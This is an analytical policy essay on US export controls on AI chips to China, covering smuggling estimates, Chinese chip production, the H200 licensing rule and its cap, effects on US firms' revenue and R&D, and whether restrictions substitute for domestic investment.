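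Besides mixing ordinary servers with AI ones, the statistics don't identify the chips inside. A high average price shows that expensive machines arrived, but a server with licensed H200s would look much the same as a smuggled one. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, uses such data more cautiously, comparing two countries' records of the same route. For 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of servers from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China.

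Physical limits are in some ways better evidence. According to Grunewald, a single Bangkok firm reportedly received the $2.5 billion of Supermicro servers when all of Thailand had only a few hundred megawatts of data-centre capacity. It is hard to see where the servers could have gone if they were not smuggled onward. Large-scale smuggling is therefore well supported, but 1.5 gigawatts is better treated as a high estimate than a measurement.

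### What China makes for itself

Huawei accounts for about three-quarters of the computing power in Chinese-designed chips. Epoch AI expects it to make about 1.5 million Ascend accelerators in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025. Those 1.5 million chips would equal 880,000 H100s, less than 4% of Nvidia's output and at most 6% across the estimate's range. CFR, an American foreign-policy think tank, also estimated 4% for 2026, assuming Huawei would make two million chips. It expected the share to fall to 2% in 2027 even if Huawei made four million, because Nvidia's chips are improving so quickly.

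Much of this output still relies on foreign parts. By Epoch AI's estimate, about 510,000 of the 1.5 million chips use stockpiled or smuggled foreign memory. Another 750,000 use a slower kind of memory instead of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which leaves only 240,000 with Chinese HBM. Huawei also bought about $500 million of processor wafers from TSMC, the Taiwanese chip manufacturer, through a shell company in 2024. The recent growth in "Chinese" chips therefore comes partly from past leaks in the controls. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026, after which Huawei's output from Chinese HBM alone could stay near 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Futurum's *Escape Velocity* is more optimistic for China and puts Chinese memory makers one product cycle behind.

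Chinese AI chip designers have ample demand. Cambricon, which is smaller than Huawei, made a profit of more than 3.7 billion yuan in nine months (Peddie, 2026, *Cambricon doubles revenue on domestic AI demand*). At an event in September, Huawei brought forward the training version of its next accelerator, the Ascend 960, by nine months. That could shorten the lag in chip performance, but Huawei admitted at the same event that it could not meet demand (Peddie, 2026, *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*).

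SMIC makes Huawei's Ascend processors and seems to have enough manufacturing capacity. SemiAnalysis earlier forecast that SMIC's advanced capacity would grow from 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. That would be enough for tens of millions of Ascend processors a year if SMIC made nothing else. Chip quality is harder to improve. SMIC's best process in mass production fits about 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, half as many as the TSMC process used for Nvidia's Rubin chips, and SMIC's next process should add only about 20%.

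To go much further, SMIC would need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which only ASML sells and China cannot buy. CSIS's *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* cites reports that a laboratory in Shenzhen has built one with the help of former ASML engineers and parts from older ASML machines. A laboratory machine is still far from ready for production, and Epoch AI does not expect China to produce advanced lithography equipment until after 2030.

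Huawei hopes to get around the problem by stacking two layers of circuits, a method it calls LogicFolding. China can still import most of the equipment for bonding the layers. But a stack works only if both layers do. In Epoch AI's example, 70% of single-layer phone chips work, so about half of two-layer stacks would. With the same density of defects, only 12% of full-sized AI processors would work, and about 1% of two-layer stacks of them. Huawei plans to use the method in phones first and in an AI accelerator only in 2030, two years after Nvidia is due to ship its own stacked chips.

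### Did the controls cause the investment?

If the export controls made China invest more in chips, they shorten the lead they are meant to protect. But China began its current chip drive in 2014 and 2015, years before the controls of October 2022. CSIS estimates that about $150 billion of public funding has gone into it, nearly three times the sum in the CHIPS Act. The state set up a national chip fund of about 139 billion yuan in 2014, a second about 1.5 times as large (204 billion) in 2019, and a third about 1.7 times as large as the second (344 billion, or about $47 billion) in May 2024. By this measure, the programme was already growing quickly before the controls and grew only slightly faster afterwards.

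The better evidence that the controls mattered is that Chinese chipmakers began buying more Chinese equipment. Before the controls tightened, Chinese equipment makers had only 10% to 15% of their home market despite years of subsidies, because chipmakers preferred foreign machines. Their share rose to 25% in 2024 and 35% in 2025. CSIS argues that chipmakers switched because they feared losing their foreign suppliers, and that industrial policy alone had failed to persuade them. American toolmakers also told CSIS that their sales in China were often still growing, but were well below what they would have been if Chinese chipmakers were not working to avoid American equipment. Triolo's essay for the Asia Society also concludes that the restrictions accelerated Chinese investment.

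Beijing might have forced this change anyway. It wanted Chinese firms to supply 70% of the country's chips by 2025, but they reached only about 30%, so officials had reason to try something stronger than subsidies. They reportedly told telecoms operators to remove all foreign chips from their networks by 2027. The gains in equipment were also probably mostly in older kinds of chips. The 9.8% fall in China's chip output in 2022, which CSIS cites as one sign that the controls did damage at first, is weak evidence because the October rules could have affected only the last three months of that year.

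On balance, the controls made Chinese companies much more willing to buy Chinese equipment, though they probably did not start the spending. China will not necessarily catch up sooner, because the same controls deny SMIC the machines it most needs.

### Possible dates

*Recursive Self-Denial*, a December 2026 study by Rhodium Group, a research firm that follows China, projects the American lead over China in total computing power under two US policies. If Washington lets Chinese companies rent American chips through large US cloud providers, the lead peaks at seven to one in 2027. By 2030 it falls to five to one if Chinese chip production grows slowly, and to three to one if it grows fast. If Washington instead enforces strict controls on smuggling, renting and H200 sales, the lead reaches twelve to one in 2027. By 2030 it rises to seventeen to one if Chinese production grows slowly, and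 falls to five to one if it grows fast.

China does not draw level by 2030 on any of these paths. If each continued at its average rate for 2027 to 2030, China would draw level in about 2034 with loose controls and fast production, and in about 2035 or 2036 with strict controls and fast production. With slow production, it would take until the mid-2040s under loose controls and would never catch up under strict ones. Trends extended that far are weak evidence, but in these projections strict controls delay parity by only a year or two when Chinese production grows fast, while the speed of production changes the date by a decade or more.

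It therefore matters a great deal whether strict controls speed up Chinese production. The lead in 2030 is five to one under strict controls with fast Chinese production, and also under loose controls with slow production. If the strict controls caused the fast production, they would have given the United States a much bigger lead in 2027 than loose controls, but no bigger a lead by 2030.

A less demanding test is when China's own factories will match Nvidia's current output. Epoch AI calculates that Huawei could make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, under generous assumptions about Chinese memory. Nvidia is making 23 million in 2026, so by this test the lead is more than four years.

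### Comparing the lead with build time

Let L be the length of the lead, counted from the day someone decides to invest, and B the build time. The new asset works for L − B years of the lead, so the share of the lead in which it is working is

(L − B) / L, or zero if B is longer than L.

The answer depends heavily on which lead the investor cares about.

| Length of the lead | Two-year power project | Four-year fab |
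|---|---|---|
| Nine months (AI models, at most) | 0 | 0 |
| Four years (chip performance) | 1/2 | 0 |
| Eight years (total computing power, earliest date above) | 3/4 | 1/2 |

A company that wants to profit from having better models can hardly build anything in time, so it would do better to get more out of the chips and electricity it has. A country that wants to use a four-year lead in chips can still add power, but only if it starts soon. If it waits a year, the new power will be available for a quarter of the lead instead of half.

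When two assets are useless without each other, planners should start with the one that takes longer to build. Suppose a data centre takes two years to build, its power supply takes three, and planners can begin only one this year and the other next year. If they begin with the power supply, both are ready after three years and can be used together for the last year of a four-year lead. If they begin with the data centre, it stands idle for two years and the power arrives just as the lead ends. When assets are useful separately, delaying any of them by a year means one year less of its use during the lead, so planners should start with the most valuable, unless it would not be finished before the lead ends anyway.

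By that logic, officials can always delay a fab that takes four years to build, because it would open too late to benefit from a four-year lead. A restriction could in this way become a substitute for investment, even if every official made a sensible calculation. But the calculation has two faults.

This calculation treats the length of the lead, L, as known. Suppose instead that the lead is equally likely to last two years or six. The average is still four, but the fab now has an even chance of operating for two years of the lead, so it averages one year instead of none. The power project still averages two years. Uncertainty about the lead therefore helps the slow project, because a long lead gives it more time to operate, while a short one cannot reduce that time below zero.

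The formula also assigns no value to anything after the lead ends. If both assets run for twenty years, the power project operates for only two of those years during the four-year lead, and the fab for none. A fab that opens just as the lead ends can still protect the country against losing its foreign suppliers after the restriction has stopped holding the rival back. Whether that protection is worth the price depends on how likely such a loss is and how much more the chips cost to make at home. If the government delays the decision until the lead has ended, the fab will not open for another four years.

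## Checking what chip companies do with withheld chips and lost revenue

When the US government bars a sale to a Chinese buyer, the chip goes to an American buyer only if one is still waiting for it. If the chipmaker can already fill every order at home, it loses the sale.

Suppose a company can make 100 chips a month and Chinese buyers order 30. When it cannot fill every order, it fills the same share of each. The effect of a ban then depends on how many chips buyers at home want.

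| Monthly orders at home | Delivered at home without a ban | Delivered at home with a ban | Chips redirected | Sales lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 80 | 100 | 20 | 0 |
| 90 | 75 | 90 | 15 | 10 |
| 60 | 60 | 60 | 0 | 30 |

In the severe shortage, buyers at home get every chip that would have gone to China, and the company sells as many as before, though perhaps at a lower price. When chips are plentiful, buyers at home gain nothing and the company loses all 30 sales. So withholding a chip can speed up an American data centre or cost the company a sale, but hardly both. People who promise that controls will bring Americans more chips and people who warn that controls will leave research short of money are largely describing different markets.

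Chips were scarce when Washington loosened its rules on the H200. According to VectorShift's summary of Nvidia's November 2025 earnings call, the company said that cloud providers had sold out and that customers were fully using even its older chips. It named power, financing, memory and foundry capacity (contract chipmaking) as constraints. *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, cites TSMC's chief executive, who put advanced capacity at "about three times short" of demand. SK Hynix had sold all its high-bandwidth memory for 2026, and the American memory maker Micron could meet only half to two-thirds of its main customers' demand.

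Even during a chip shortage, blocking a sale abroad may not help anyone at home. It helps only if American operators have the electricity to run more chips and the blocked chip uses the same scarce inputs as the chips they want. The trade lawyer Thomas Howell doubts that the H200 shares those inputs, but he compares it with Vera Rubin. CNAS compares it with Blackwell, the generation in between, which uses the same TSMC process and packaging as the H200. Both are probably right. Withholding H200s could free up capacity for American orders while those orders were mainly for Blackwell chips, but it frees up less as customers move to Rubin, which Nvidia had begun to ship by November 2026.

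### The conditions on H200 sales

BIS wrote the January 2026 H200 rule for a market where chips are scarce. To get case-by-case review, an exporter must certify several things about American supply and back them with data. Otherwise the presumption of denial still applies.

The exporter must certify that sales to China will not delay any existing or new American order. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, this covers orders for any of the company's advanced chips, so Nvidia must count customers waiting for Blackwell and Rubin as well as for the H200. Under a strict reading, a company that has sold out could never certify this. But the rule allows for "normal lead times" without defining them, and after two years of shortage a wait of many months may well seem normal.

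The exporter must also certify that chips for China will not take foundry capacity that would otherwise make similar or better chips for American users. Nobody outside the exporter and its manufacturer can easily tell what the foundry would have made instead. The condition is easiest to meet for H200s already in a warehouse, because selling them uses no foundry capacity. CNAS thinks exporters cannot credibly make either promise while so much of the supply chain is oversubscribed. It also points out that the rule protects only American customers, so chips for China could still displace orders from allies.

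Under the 50% cap, a company's cumulative exports of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what it has shipped for use in the United States since the product first went on sale. BIS measures both amounts in total processing performance. Past American purchases therefore raise the cap even if Americans no longer want the chip. Nvidia's whole Hopper family, which includes the H200, brought in only about $2 billion in the quarter to October 2025, according to VectorShift. A cap based on current sales would have allowed at most about $1 billion a quarter. The cumulative cap allows many times more, because American buyers bought so many H200s before moving on to Blackwell.

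Before export, an independent laboratory located and headquartered in the United States, with no financial stake in the sale, must confirm that the chips are no more powerful than the licence application states. It may test a representative sample from each batch instead of every chip. This testing does not check the promises about supply. BIS says it will routinely verify the relevant parts of the certifications, by whatever methods it thinks appropriate.

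Testing the chips in the United States also lets the government tax them. The more lenient review applies only to exports from the United States, and a shipment straight from Taiwan to China still faces a presumption of denial. An H200 made in Taiwan therefore has to go to the United States before China, and customs officials can collect the 25% duty when it arrives. CNAS suggests that this detour may be a way around the constitutional restrictions on taxing exports. The H200 and AMD's MI325X are the only chips that meet the rule's conditions and are also subject to the tariff.

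In principle, the duty also favours American buyers. If Nvidia pays it, a sale to China has to bring in more before the duty to be worth as much as a sale at home. But Chinese buyers have been willing to pay far more than a 25% premium. An eight-chip H200 server cost more than 6 million yuan on the mainland at the end of October 2026, about three times its price a year earlier, according to *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), a Reuters report published by AsiaOne.

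CNAS considers the safeguards almost entirely unenforceable. It sees the rule as more a statement of current policy than a firm limit, since the administration can approve exports above the cap whenever it likes. This criticism is fair for the supply conditions, which depend on what a company says it would have done otherwise, but it seems a little harsh on the testing requirement, which is fairly concrete.

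### How many chips the cap allows

CNAS's estimate of the cap is simple enough to do by hand. It starts from Epoch AI's estimate that Nvidia had sold 4.3 million Hopper chips by the end of 2025, and it judges from the H200's release date that about 2 million of them were H200s. It assumes that buyers in the United States took 85%. Half of that is the cap:

2,000,000 × 0.85 × 0.5 = 850,000 chips

AMD's MI325X adds the equivalent of about 41,000 more H200s, for a total of roughly 890,000. If the administration also licensed the H100 and every other chip the rule newly allows, China could buy the equivalent of 2.3 million H200s.

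The 85% figure is the weakest part of the estimate. CNAS takes it from the American share of the world's AI supercomputers outside China in early 2025, which covers many kinds of chips and doesn't directly measure who bought H200s. An error of ten percentage points would change the estimated cap by 100,000 chips. The 2 million figure is also an estimate. Nvidia has to give BIS the real numbers when it applies for a licence, so officials can calculate the cap much more accurately than outsiders can.

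CNAS describes the cap as more than twice what Chinese factories would make in 2026, which it estimated at the equivalent of 390,000 H200s. Epoch AI later estimated 880,000 H100-equivalents for Huawei alone. The H200 has more memory than the H100 but the same arithmetic speed, so by Epoch's estimate the cap equals about one year of Huawei's production.

For American buyers, the same number is small. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make 23 million H100-equivalents in 2026, and 850,000 is less than 4% of that. The gain from redirecting the capacity could be somewhat larger, since newer chips provide more computing power per wafer. Still, sending every H200 allowed under the cap to American buyers instead would have meant a one-time increase of a few per cent in the domestic supply of computing power.

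### What Chinese buyers received

Nvidia said in late February that it had not yet earned any revenue from the small amounts of H200s the US government had approved for Chinese customers. In May, Reuters reported that the US had approved sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. By then the main obstacle was the Chinese government, which wanted Chinese companies to depend less on American technology. In July, Chinese officials reportedly told companies that they could buy limited numbers of H200s for training models, possibly fewer than 200,000 in total, but should run the finished models on Chinese processors.

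According to AsiaOne, several large internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 H200s by early November, while around 600,000 were in Hong Kong pending permission to enter the mainland. Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries* reports that most of the licensed chips had to stay in Hong Kong, which lacks the electricity to run them.

Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, told investors on 17 November that the company had sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter to 25 October. She said the company was no longer shipping them but did not say why, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). At an illustrative price of $25,000 per chip, those sales would amount to 96,000 chips, about a ninth of the cap. The 25% duty on them would come to at most $600 million,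 just over 1% of what the CHIPS Act set aside.

These sales seem too small for a stockpile of 600,000 chips. At the same price, that many chips would be worth $15 billion, more than six times what Nvidia reported. Earlier quarters are unlikely to account for the rest, because in its previous results Nvidia assumed no data-centre computing revenue from China for the coming quarter. Nvidia or its distributors may still own most of the chips in Hong Kong, or the two anonymous sources for the 600,000 figure may have overstated it.

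If the stockpile is real, it matters when TSMC made the chips. Any left over from earlier production took little supply away from American buyers. Any that TSMC made in 2026 for Chinese customers used process and packaging capacity that could have gone to Blackwell chips, and so far nobody is using them. That would be a serious failure of the foundry condition. What Nvidia does with the chips now will help show how scarce supply is at home. If American data centres buy them at close to full price, there was a queue, but if Nvidia has to write them down, there was no queue for that particular chip.

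BIS's supply conditions also do not cover products that need no licence. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have reportedly ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, a weaker Nvidia product that complies with the export rules, worth more than $35 billion at list prices. That is almost fifteen times Nvidia's licensed Hopper sales in the quarter. To the extent that the cards compete with data-centre chips for factory capacity, they may be the largest drain on American supply.

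The year 2026 is a poor test of whether chips barred from China go to American buyers. Washington relaxed its restriction, but Beijing imposed one of its own, so relatively few chips reached Chinese data centres. The best evidence would be the data exporters have to give BIS on how long American buyers wait, but BIS keeps licence applications confidential. The argument that barred chips go to American buyers is sound in a shortage. On the available evidence, it probably held for some production in 2025 and early 2026, but the quantities are small compared with Nvidia's total output.

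### Suppliers that lost blacklisted customers

The most careful evidence on lost sales comes from the New York Fed study by Crosignani and colleagues, revised in February 2025. They identified Chinese organisations that BIS had added to three lists: the Entity List, the Military End User List, and the Unverified List, which names buyers that BIS has been unable to check. They then used a commercial database of supplier relationships to look for American companies that were selling to those organisations when BIS listed them.

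They compared each affected supplier with other American exporters to China of similar size in the same industry whose customers BIS had not listed, from three years before the listing to three years after. A trade war or an industry slump should hit both groups, so the comparison avoids much of the error in a simple before-and-after study.

Over the 20 trading days after a listing, the affected suppliers' share prices fell 2.5% more than market movements would predict. The loss averaged $857 million per supplier and totaled about $130 billion across all 156. This total is shareholders' forecast of lost future profits. A few very large companies probably account for much of it, since the average affected supplier in the company accounts has $15 billion of assets, while the median has only $1.9 billion.

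The accounts suggest that investors were right to worry. Compared with similar companies, affected suppliers' revenue fell by 8.6%, employment by 6.6%, and operating profit by a quarter of its usual level. Banks cut their term lending to these companies, charged them more and set shorter repayment periods. Capital spending did not fall significantly, and the estimated change is slightly positive. Crosignani and colleagues take this to mean that the controls left the companies' long-term opportunities largely intact but forced them into short-term cuts, mostly of staff.

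The suppliers' total number of customers fell by about 13%. In the three years after a listing, they gained no significant number of customers in the United States (reshoring) or in friendly countries (friendshoring). The American share of their customers rose only because they had fewer Chinese ones. These companies look like the one in the example above with 60 orders at home, for which a ban redirects nothing.

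They also gave up more Chinese business than the law required. They ended 50% to 75% more relationships with Chinese customers that BIS had not listed, perhaps because they feared those customers would resell the goods or be listed next. They also took on fewer new Chinese customers. The paper reports a drop of 60% to 68%, but its coefficients imply about 40%, and the larger figures seem to come from dropping a minus sign.

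Competitors abroad picked up some of the business, and revenue rose by roughly 14% to 17% at companies in allied countries that supplied the listed Chinese organisations. Girishankar and Borman replied to Marco Macchiavelli, one of the study's authors, in CSIS's *Back & Forth 5*. They accept that controls cost American companies sales, but argue that a company's position relative to its foreign competitors matters more. These listings hurt American suppliers by that standard too. Girishankar and Borman would answer that effective controls block foreign sales as well, and the October 2022 rules, which can also apply to goods made abroad, come closer to doing that.

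The study does not cover those rules. It counts only controls on named organisations and leaves out BIS's October 2022 decision to restrict advanced chips for the whole of China. Its share-price events run from 2010 to 2022, and its company accounts stop in 2022. Many of the affected suppliers make ordinary electronics or industrial machinery, and few are likely to have had a waiting list of American customers like Nvidia's.

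The study also does not measure R&D spending. This is a large gap for chip designers, which own no factories and invest mainly by paying engineers. A designer could cancel a whole generation of chips with little change in its capital spending. The fall in employment might include engineers, but the study does not separate them from other staff.

### Research spending during the AI boom

Andreas Schumacher's study for CSIS measures R&D spending at the 30 companies that made up the Philadelphia Semiconductor Index, a stock-market index of leading chip companies, at the end of September 2024. Schumacher read their earnings calls and sorted the companies into those affected by the 2019 listing of Huawei, those affected by the October 2022 controls, and the rest. Two companies belonged to both affected groups. He compared each company's R&D spending in the two years before each measure with the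 two years after and averaged the results, weighting every company equally.

After the 2022 controls, R&D rose by 68% at affected companies and by 27% at the others. Schumacher also found no company telling investors that the controls had reduced its innovation. These findings don't by themselves show that the controls did no harm, or that they helped.

BIS chose which products to restrict by how useful they were for AI, and demand for those products soared after ChatGPT appeared, nearly eight weeks after the October 2022 rules. The companies affected by the controls were therefore also selling into the fastest-growing market in the industry. Suppose the boom alone would have raised their R&D by 90%. Then the controls held it back by 22 percentage points, and Schumacher would still have found growth of 68% at these companies against 27% in the comparison group. If the boom alone would have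 raised it by 50%, the controls would seem to have helped. His data can't show which of these happened. A better comparison group would be companies that also sell AI hardware but never sold much of it to China.

Schumacher acknowledges this and lists the AI market as the first of four possible explanations. The other three are government subsidies such as those in the CHIPS Act, excellent customers and suppliers that remained outside China, and profits and market shares large enough to absorb a loss. His choice of companies may also make the controls look less harmful than they were, because he used the index as it stood two years after the rules, and a company that had shrunk badly by then could have dropped out of it.

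The 2019 listing is in some ways a better test, because Huawei's suppliers weren't benefiting from a boom that other companies missed. R&D rose by about 30% in both groups, and patent filings rose by 21% at affected companies and 12% at the others. That is mildly reassuring, but BIS went on to license a great deal of trade with Huawei, so the suppliers may not have lost enough revenue to affect their research.

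### What full decoupling might cost

ITIF's *Decoupling Risks*, published in November 2025, gives the largest estimate of damage. It models American chip companies losing all their sales to China, including memory, sensors and chips for cars and phones as well as AI accelerators. It states that this scenario is hypothetical and that the actual controls are much more limited.

In 2024, American companies sold $77 billion of chips in China, about half the Chinese market. Full decoupling would eliminate all of those sales in the first year. ITIF estimates the effect on R&D by multiplying the lost revenue by the share of revenue the industry spends on R&D, which was 17.7% in 2024. By this estimate, R&D spending would fall from about $56 billion to about $43 billion. Five years later, it would be $15.3 billion lower than without decoupling.

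The model also has milder versions.

| Scenario | Share of Chinese revenue lost | First-year sales loss | First-year fall in R&D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full decoupling | 100% | $77 billion | about $14 billion |
| Half | 50% | $38 billion | about $7 billion |
| Quarter | 25% | $19 billion | about $3 billion |
| Entity List | 10% | $8 billion | about $1 billion |

None of these is an estimate of what the controls since 2022 have done. The fall in R&D is also an assumption of the model. Research is fixed at 17.7% of revenue, so the model can't be used to test whether losing revenue reduces research. ITIF calls a fixed share conservative because it thinks companies usually spend a smaller share on research when revenue falls. But a company that keeps its engineers in a bad year would spend a larger share.

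Two more assumptions fit the AI controls badly. ITIF assumes that Washington does not use the foreign direct product rule, though it does for AI chips. Without the rule, competitors are free to take over the lost sales, and in the model South Korean companies gain the most, at $21 billion, while Chinese companies gain $9 billion. The model also leaves out American buyers waiting for chips, so it counts a chip that Nvidia cannot sell in China as lost revenue even if Microsoft would have bought it the next day. That is much more reasonable for the car chips and sensors in the full scenario, which have no such queue of buyers.

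### Why the results differ

Revenue lost to a restriction reduces investment only if the company cannot sell the product to someone else and cannot, or will not, fund the research another way. The New York Fed study is strong evidence for the first condition, because companies that lost a blacklisted customer mostly failed to replace it. It is weaker evidence for the second, because capital spending held up and the study did not measure R&D. The companies Schumacher studied had booming sales elsewhere, so the first condition probably did not hold for most of them. ITIF assumes that both conditions hold for every chip.

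The numbers are also closer than they look. ITIF's Entity List scenario costs the American chip industry $7.7 billion, or about 2.4% of its revenue, while the New York Fed study found a loss of 8.6%. But ITIF's percentage is for the whole industry, and the New York Fed study covers only companies that had a listed customer, so a large loss at those companies can be a small loss across the industry.

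On this evidence, the October 2022 controls probably did not reduce total R&D at the leading AI chip companies below its earlier level during the boom. We don't know whether it would have grown faster with access to China. The controls are more likely to reduce R&D at companies whose products are less sought after, and at all companies if demand for AI chips falls. A company could then move from the top row of the first table to the bottom row within a year or so, and would be without Chinese revenue when it could least afford to be.

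### What company accounts show

The effect of lost Chinese revenue should be easiest to see at Nvidia, since analysts estimated that China made up 20% to 25% of its data-centre sales before the controls. In the quarter to October 2025, Nvidia sold only about $50 million of H20 chips in China. Yet its total revenue grew by a record $10 billion over the previous quarter, according to NVIDIA's *NVDA Q3 2026 Earnings Call* (2025).

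A year later, Nvidia's quarterly revenue had doubled again, to $115.8 billion, and licensed Hopper sales to China made up about 2% of it. Operating expenses, which include R&D as well as sales and administration, rose 57%, from $5.8 billion to $9.2 billion, so Nvidia probably did not cut its research for lack of Chinese sales. Revenue rose faster, by 103%, so at Nvidia at least, R&D does not seem to follow revenue in the fixed proportion that ITIF assumes.

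Nvidia is not short of cash. In the same quarter it returned $28.1 billion to shareholders, three times its operating expenses, and in September its board approved another $150 billion of share buybacks. Jensen Huang estimates the Chinese market at $50 billion a year, or $12.5 billion a quarter. At Nvidia's gross margin of about 75%, sales of that size would bring in roughly $9 billion a quarter before operating costs and tax, about a third of what the company paid out to shareholders. If Washington reopened the market, most of the extra money would probably go to shareholders too.

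Despite the payouts, the smaller market may still have discouraged particular projects. If Nvidia dropped a chip because it could not sell it in China, the change would hardly show in the company's total spending.

Capital spending is a poor guide to Nvidia's investment too, because the company pays for capacity largely by promising to buy what its suppliers make. By October 2025, Nvidia had $50.3 billion of supply-related commitments, partly to secure components that take a long time to make. It had also signed $26 billion of multi-year agreements to rent cloud computing, up from $12.6 billion a quarter earlier, partly for its own research. Promises to buy wafers from TSMC or memory from SK Hynix mostly support factories in Taiwan and South Korea, so Nvidia can invest more every year without adding much to US manufacturing capacity.

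Nvidia's results cannot represent the rest of the industry. AMD has much less at stake in the H200 rule, since its share of the cap is about a twentieth of Nvidia's. But AMD is a smaller company with a weaker position in AI, so a lost Chinese order could matter more to its decision on whether to develop the next chip. A sign of this would be AMD's spending on data-centre chips growing more slowly than its spending on products it can still sell in China.

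The American equipment makers, chiefly Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA, are the hardest test. China buys a lot of chipmaking equipment, and a machine withheld from SMIC has another buyer only if TSMC, Samsung, Intel or a memory maker is expanding faster than the toolmakers can supply it. The toolmakers' Chinese sales were often still growing, as they told CSIS. But their research may have grown more slowly than Schumacher's average of 68%, which gives chip designers and toolmakers the same weight. If the toolmakers cut research while they keep buying back shares, they still have cash to spend, so the smaller market is the more likely reason for the cut. If they cut both, lost revenue is probably causing the damage that critics of the controls predict.

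## Checking whether governments that restrict exports also invest

A timeline of a government's export rules and its public spending on chips and research shows where to look for evidence of whether it treats an export ban as a reason to invest at home or as permission to stop investing. The evidence itself could be legislators citing the controls when they vote for money, officials telling a hearing that a ban has made a programme less urgent, or a stated reason for a change in a budget.

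Each spending decision also needs a baseline, such as last year's budget or an amount Congress had already authorised. It helps to know when work on the decision began, since a bill can take years to pass Congress.

### The American record

| Period | Export restrictions | Public spending |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to January 2021 | BIS puts Huawei and then SMIC on the Entity List | Congress authorises chip subsidies but provides no money |
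| August to October 2022 | BIS issues the first controls on AI chips for all of China | Biden signs the CHIPS and Science Act |
| October 2023 to March 2024 | BIS tightens the chip thresholds | Congress gives the National Science Foundation (NSF) about $9 billion, after authorising almost $16 billion |
| March to May 2025 | BIS requires licences for the H20 and stops enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule | The White House reorganises the CHIPS programme and proposes cutting the NSF by more than half |
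| July to August 2025 | BIS approves the H20 in return for 15% of the proceeds | Congress raises the chip investment credit from 25% to 35%; the Commerce Department takes back $7.4 billion meant for chip research |
| January 2026 | BIS opens case-by-case review for the H200 | Congress rejects most of the proposed NSF cut |
| November 2026 | BIS restricts remote access | Senators introduce a bill to extend the credit |

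President Biden signed the CHIPS Act on 9 August 2022, and BIS issued the first chip controls 59 days later. Investment came first if the table begins in 2022, but restriction came first if it begins in 2019. Steinfeld recounts in *Chips, China and Choke Points*, a law-review article, that BIS listed Huawei in May 2019, tightened the rules on it in August 2020 and listed SMIC that December. Congress authorised chip subsidies only weeks after the SMIC listing, but senators had proposed them in the summer of 2020, and Congress took another 19 months to provide the money.

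The closeness of the dates is also less striking than it looks, because Washington changes its export rules so often. A spending decision made on a random day between the signing of the CHIPS Act and early December 2026 would have had about a 65% chance of falling within three months before or after a rule change, counting changes from October 2022 onwards.

The CHIPS Act's one explicit link between investment and restrictions is that companies taking its grants must accept limits on expanding chip production in China. Congress was using the money to extend the restrictions, so this link isn't evidence that restrictions bring investment. Steinfeld suggests that the subsidies could also be seen as compensation for what the controls cost American firms. That seems doubtful, since most of the grants went to chip manufacturers, while designers such as Nvidia lost the restricted AI sales.

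As Commerce Secretary from 2021 to January 2025, Gina Raimondo oversaw both the export controls, through BIS, and the CHIPS grants. In February 2024 she gave a speech on why the country had to invest, which CSIS published as *Secretary Raimondo* (2024). She cited demand for AI chips, the danger of relying on one part of the world for them, China's spending, and the car workers sent home during the pandemic because a single cheap chip was missing. Her prepared remarks did not mention the export controls or the time they might gain, so the controls apparently played little part in her argument for the money. By the time of the speech, companies had announced $200 billion of chip plants, though her department had not yet paid out any grants.

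Five months after BIS tightened the chip rules in October 2023, Congress gave the NSF, the main federal funder of university science outside medicine, less than the year before and far less than the CHIPS and Science Act had authorised. This was much more likely due to a cap on most domestic spending, which Congress had set in 2023 as part of a deal to raise the federal debt limit, than to export restrictions taking the place of investment. The cap would have limited the NSF's budget whatever BIS did.

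Events in the summer of 2025 fit substitution even less well. If restrictions replace investment, the government should spend more when it loosens them. The Commerce Department let Nvidia sell the H20 again and, in the same month, took back $7.4 billion from Natcast, the non-profit it had chosen under Raimondo to run a national chip research centre. Restrictions and research funding both fell, as they would if they were complements. But the department said it took the money back because its predecessors had set Natcast up unlawfully, a reason unrelated to China.

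In July 2025, Congress passed a tax law that raised the credit for chip factories. The Council on Foreign Relations' *How OBBBA Reshaped U.S. Clean Tech Manufacturing, in Charts* shows that the same law removed incentives for making several clean-energy technologies, or ended them sooner. A government complacent about its lead in chips would be unlikely to raise the chip credit. The law looks more like a change in which industries the majority wanted to support.

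The year 2026 is perhaps the best natural test, because the government loosened its export controls in January and tightened them in November. The investment credit stayed at 35% throughout, and companies still had to start construction by 31 December 2026 to claim it. Budgets change slowly, so the government could still respond to the November rule, but it had ten months to respond to the January loosening.

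On 19 November 2026, the rule on remote access took effect and Senators John Cornyn and Mark Kelly introduced a bill to extend the chip credit by five years. The shared date is poor evidence of a paired strategy, because other pressures would have produced the same bill without any export rule. Park Ji-eun (2026), in the Korean news report *Pressing With Tariffs, Pushing to Extend Tax Credits*, traces the campaign for an extension back to May, when the chip-equipment industry's association wrote to Congress. The leaders of the Senate Finance Committee backed the idea in August. Cornyn and Kelly represent Texas and Arizona, where Samsung and TSMC have their main American plants, and the credit's deadline was six weeks away when they introduced the bill.

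The rule also originated separately from the CHIPS grants. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule. The Commerce Department, which runs the grants, published it.

People arguing about the credit don't seem to be arguing about export controls either. Michel (2026), in *CHIPS Act Tax Credit*, wants Congress to let it expire because it subsidises data centres and the AI build-out. That objection to subsidies would apply just as well if China could buy every chip it wanted. On the other side, Park quotes Pat Gelsinger, Intel's former chief executive, who pairs public investment with taxes on imports. He says that tariffs give companies a reason to build in America, that tax credits make it affordable, and that neither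 can replace the other.

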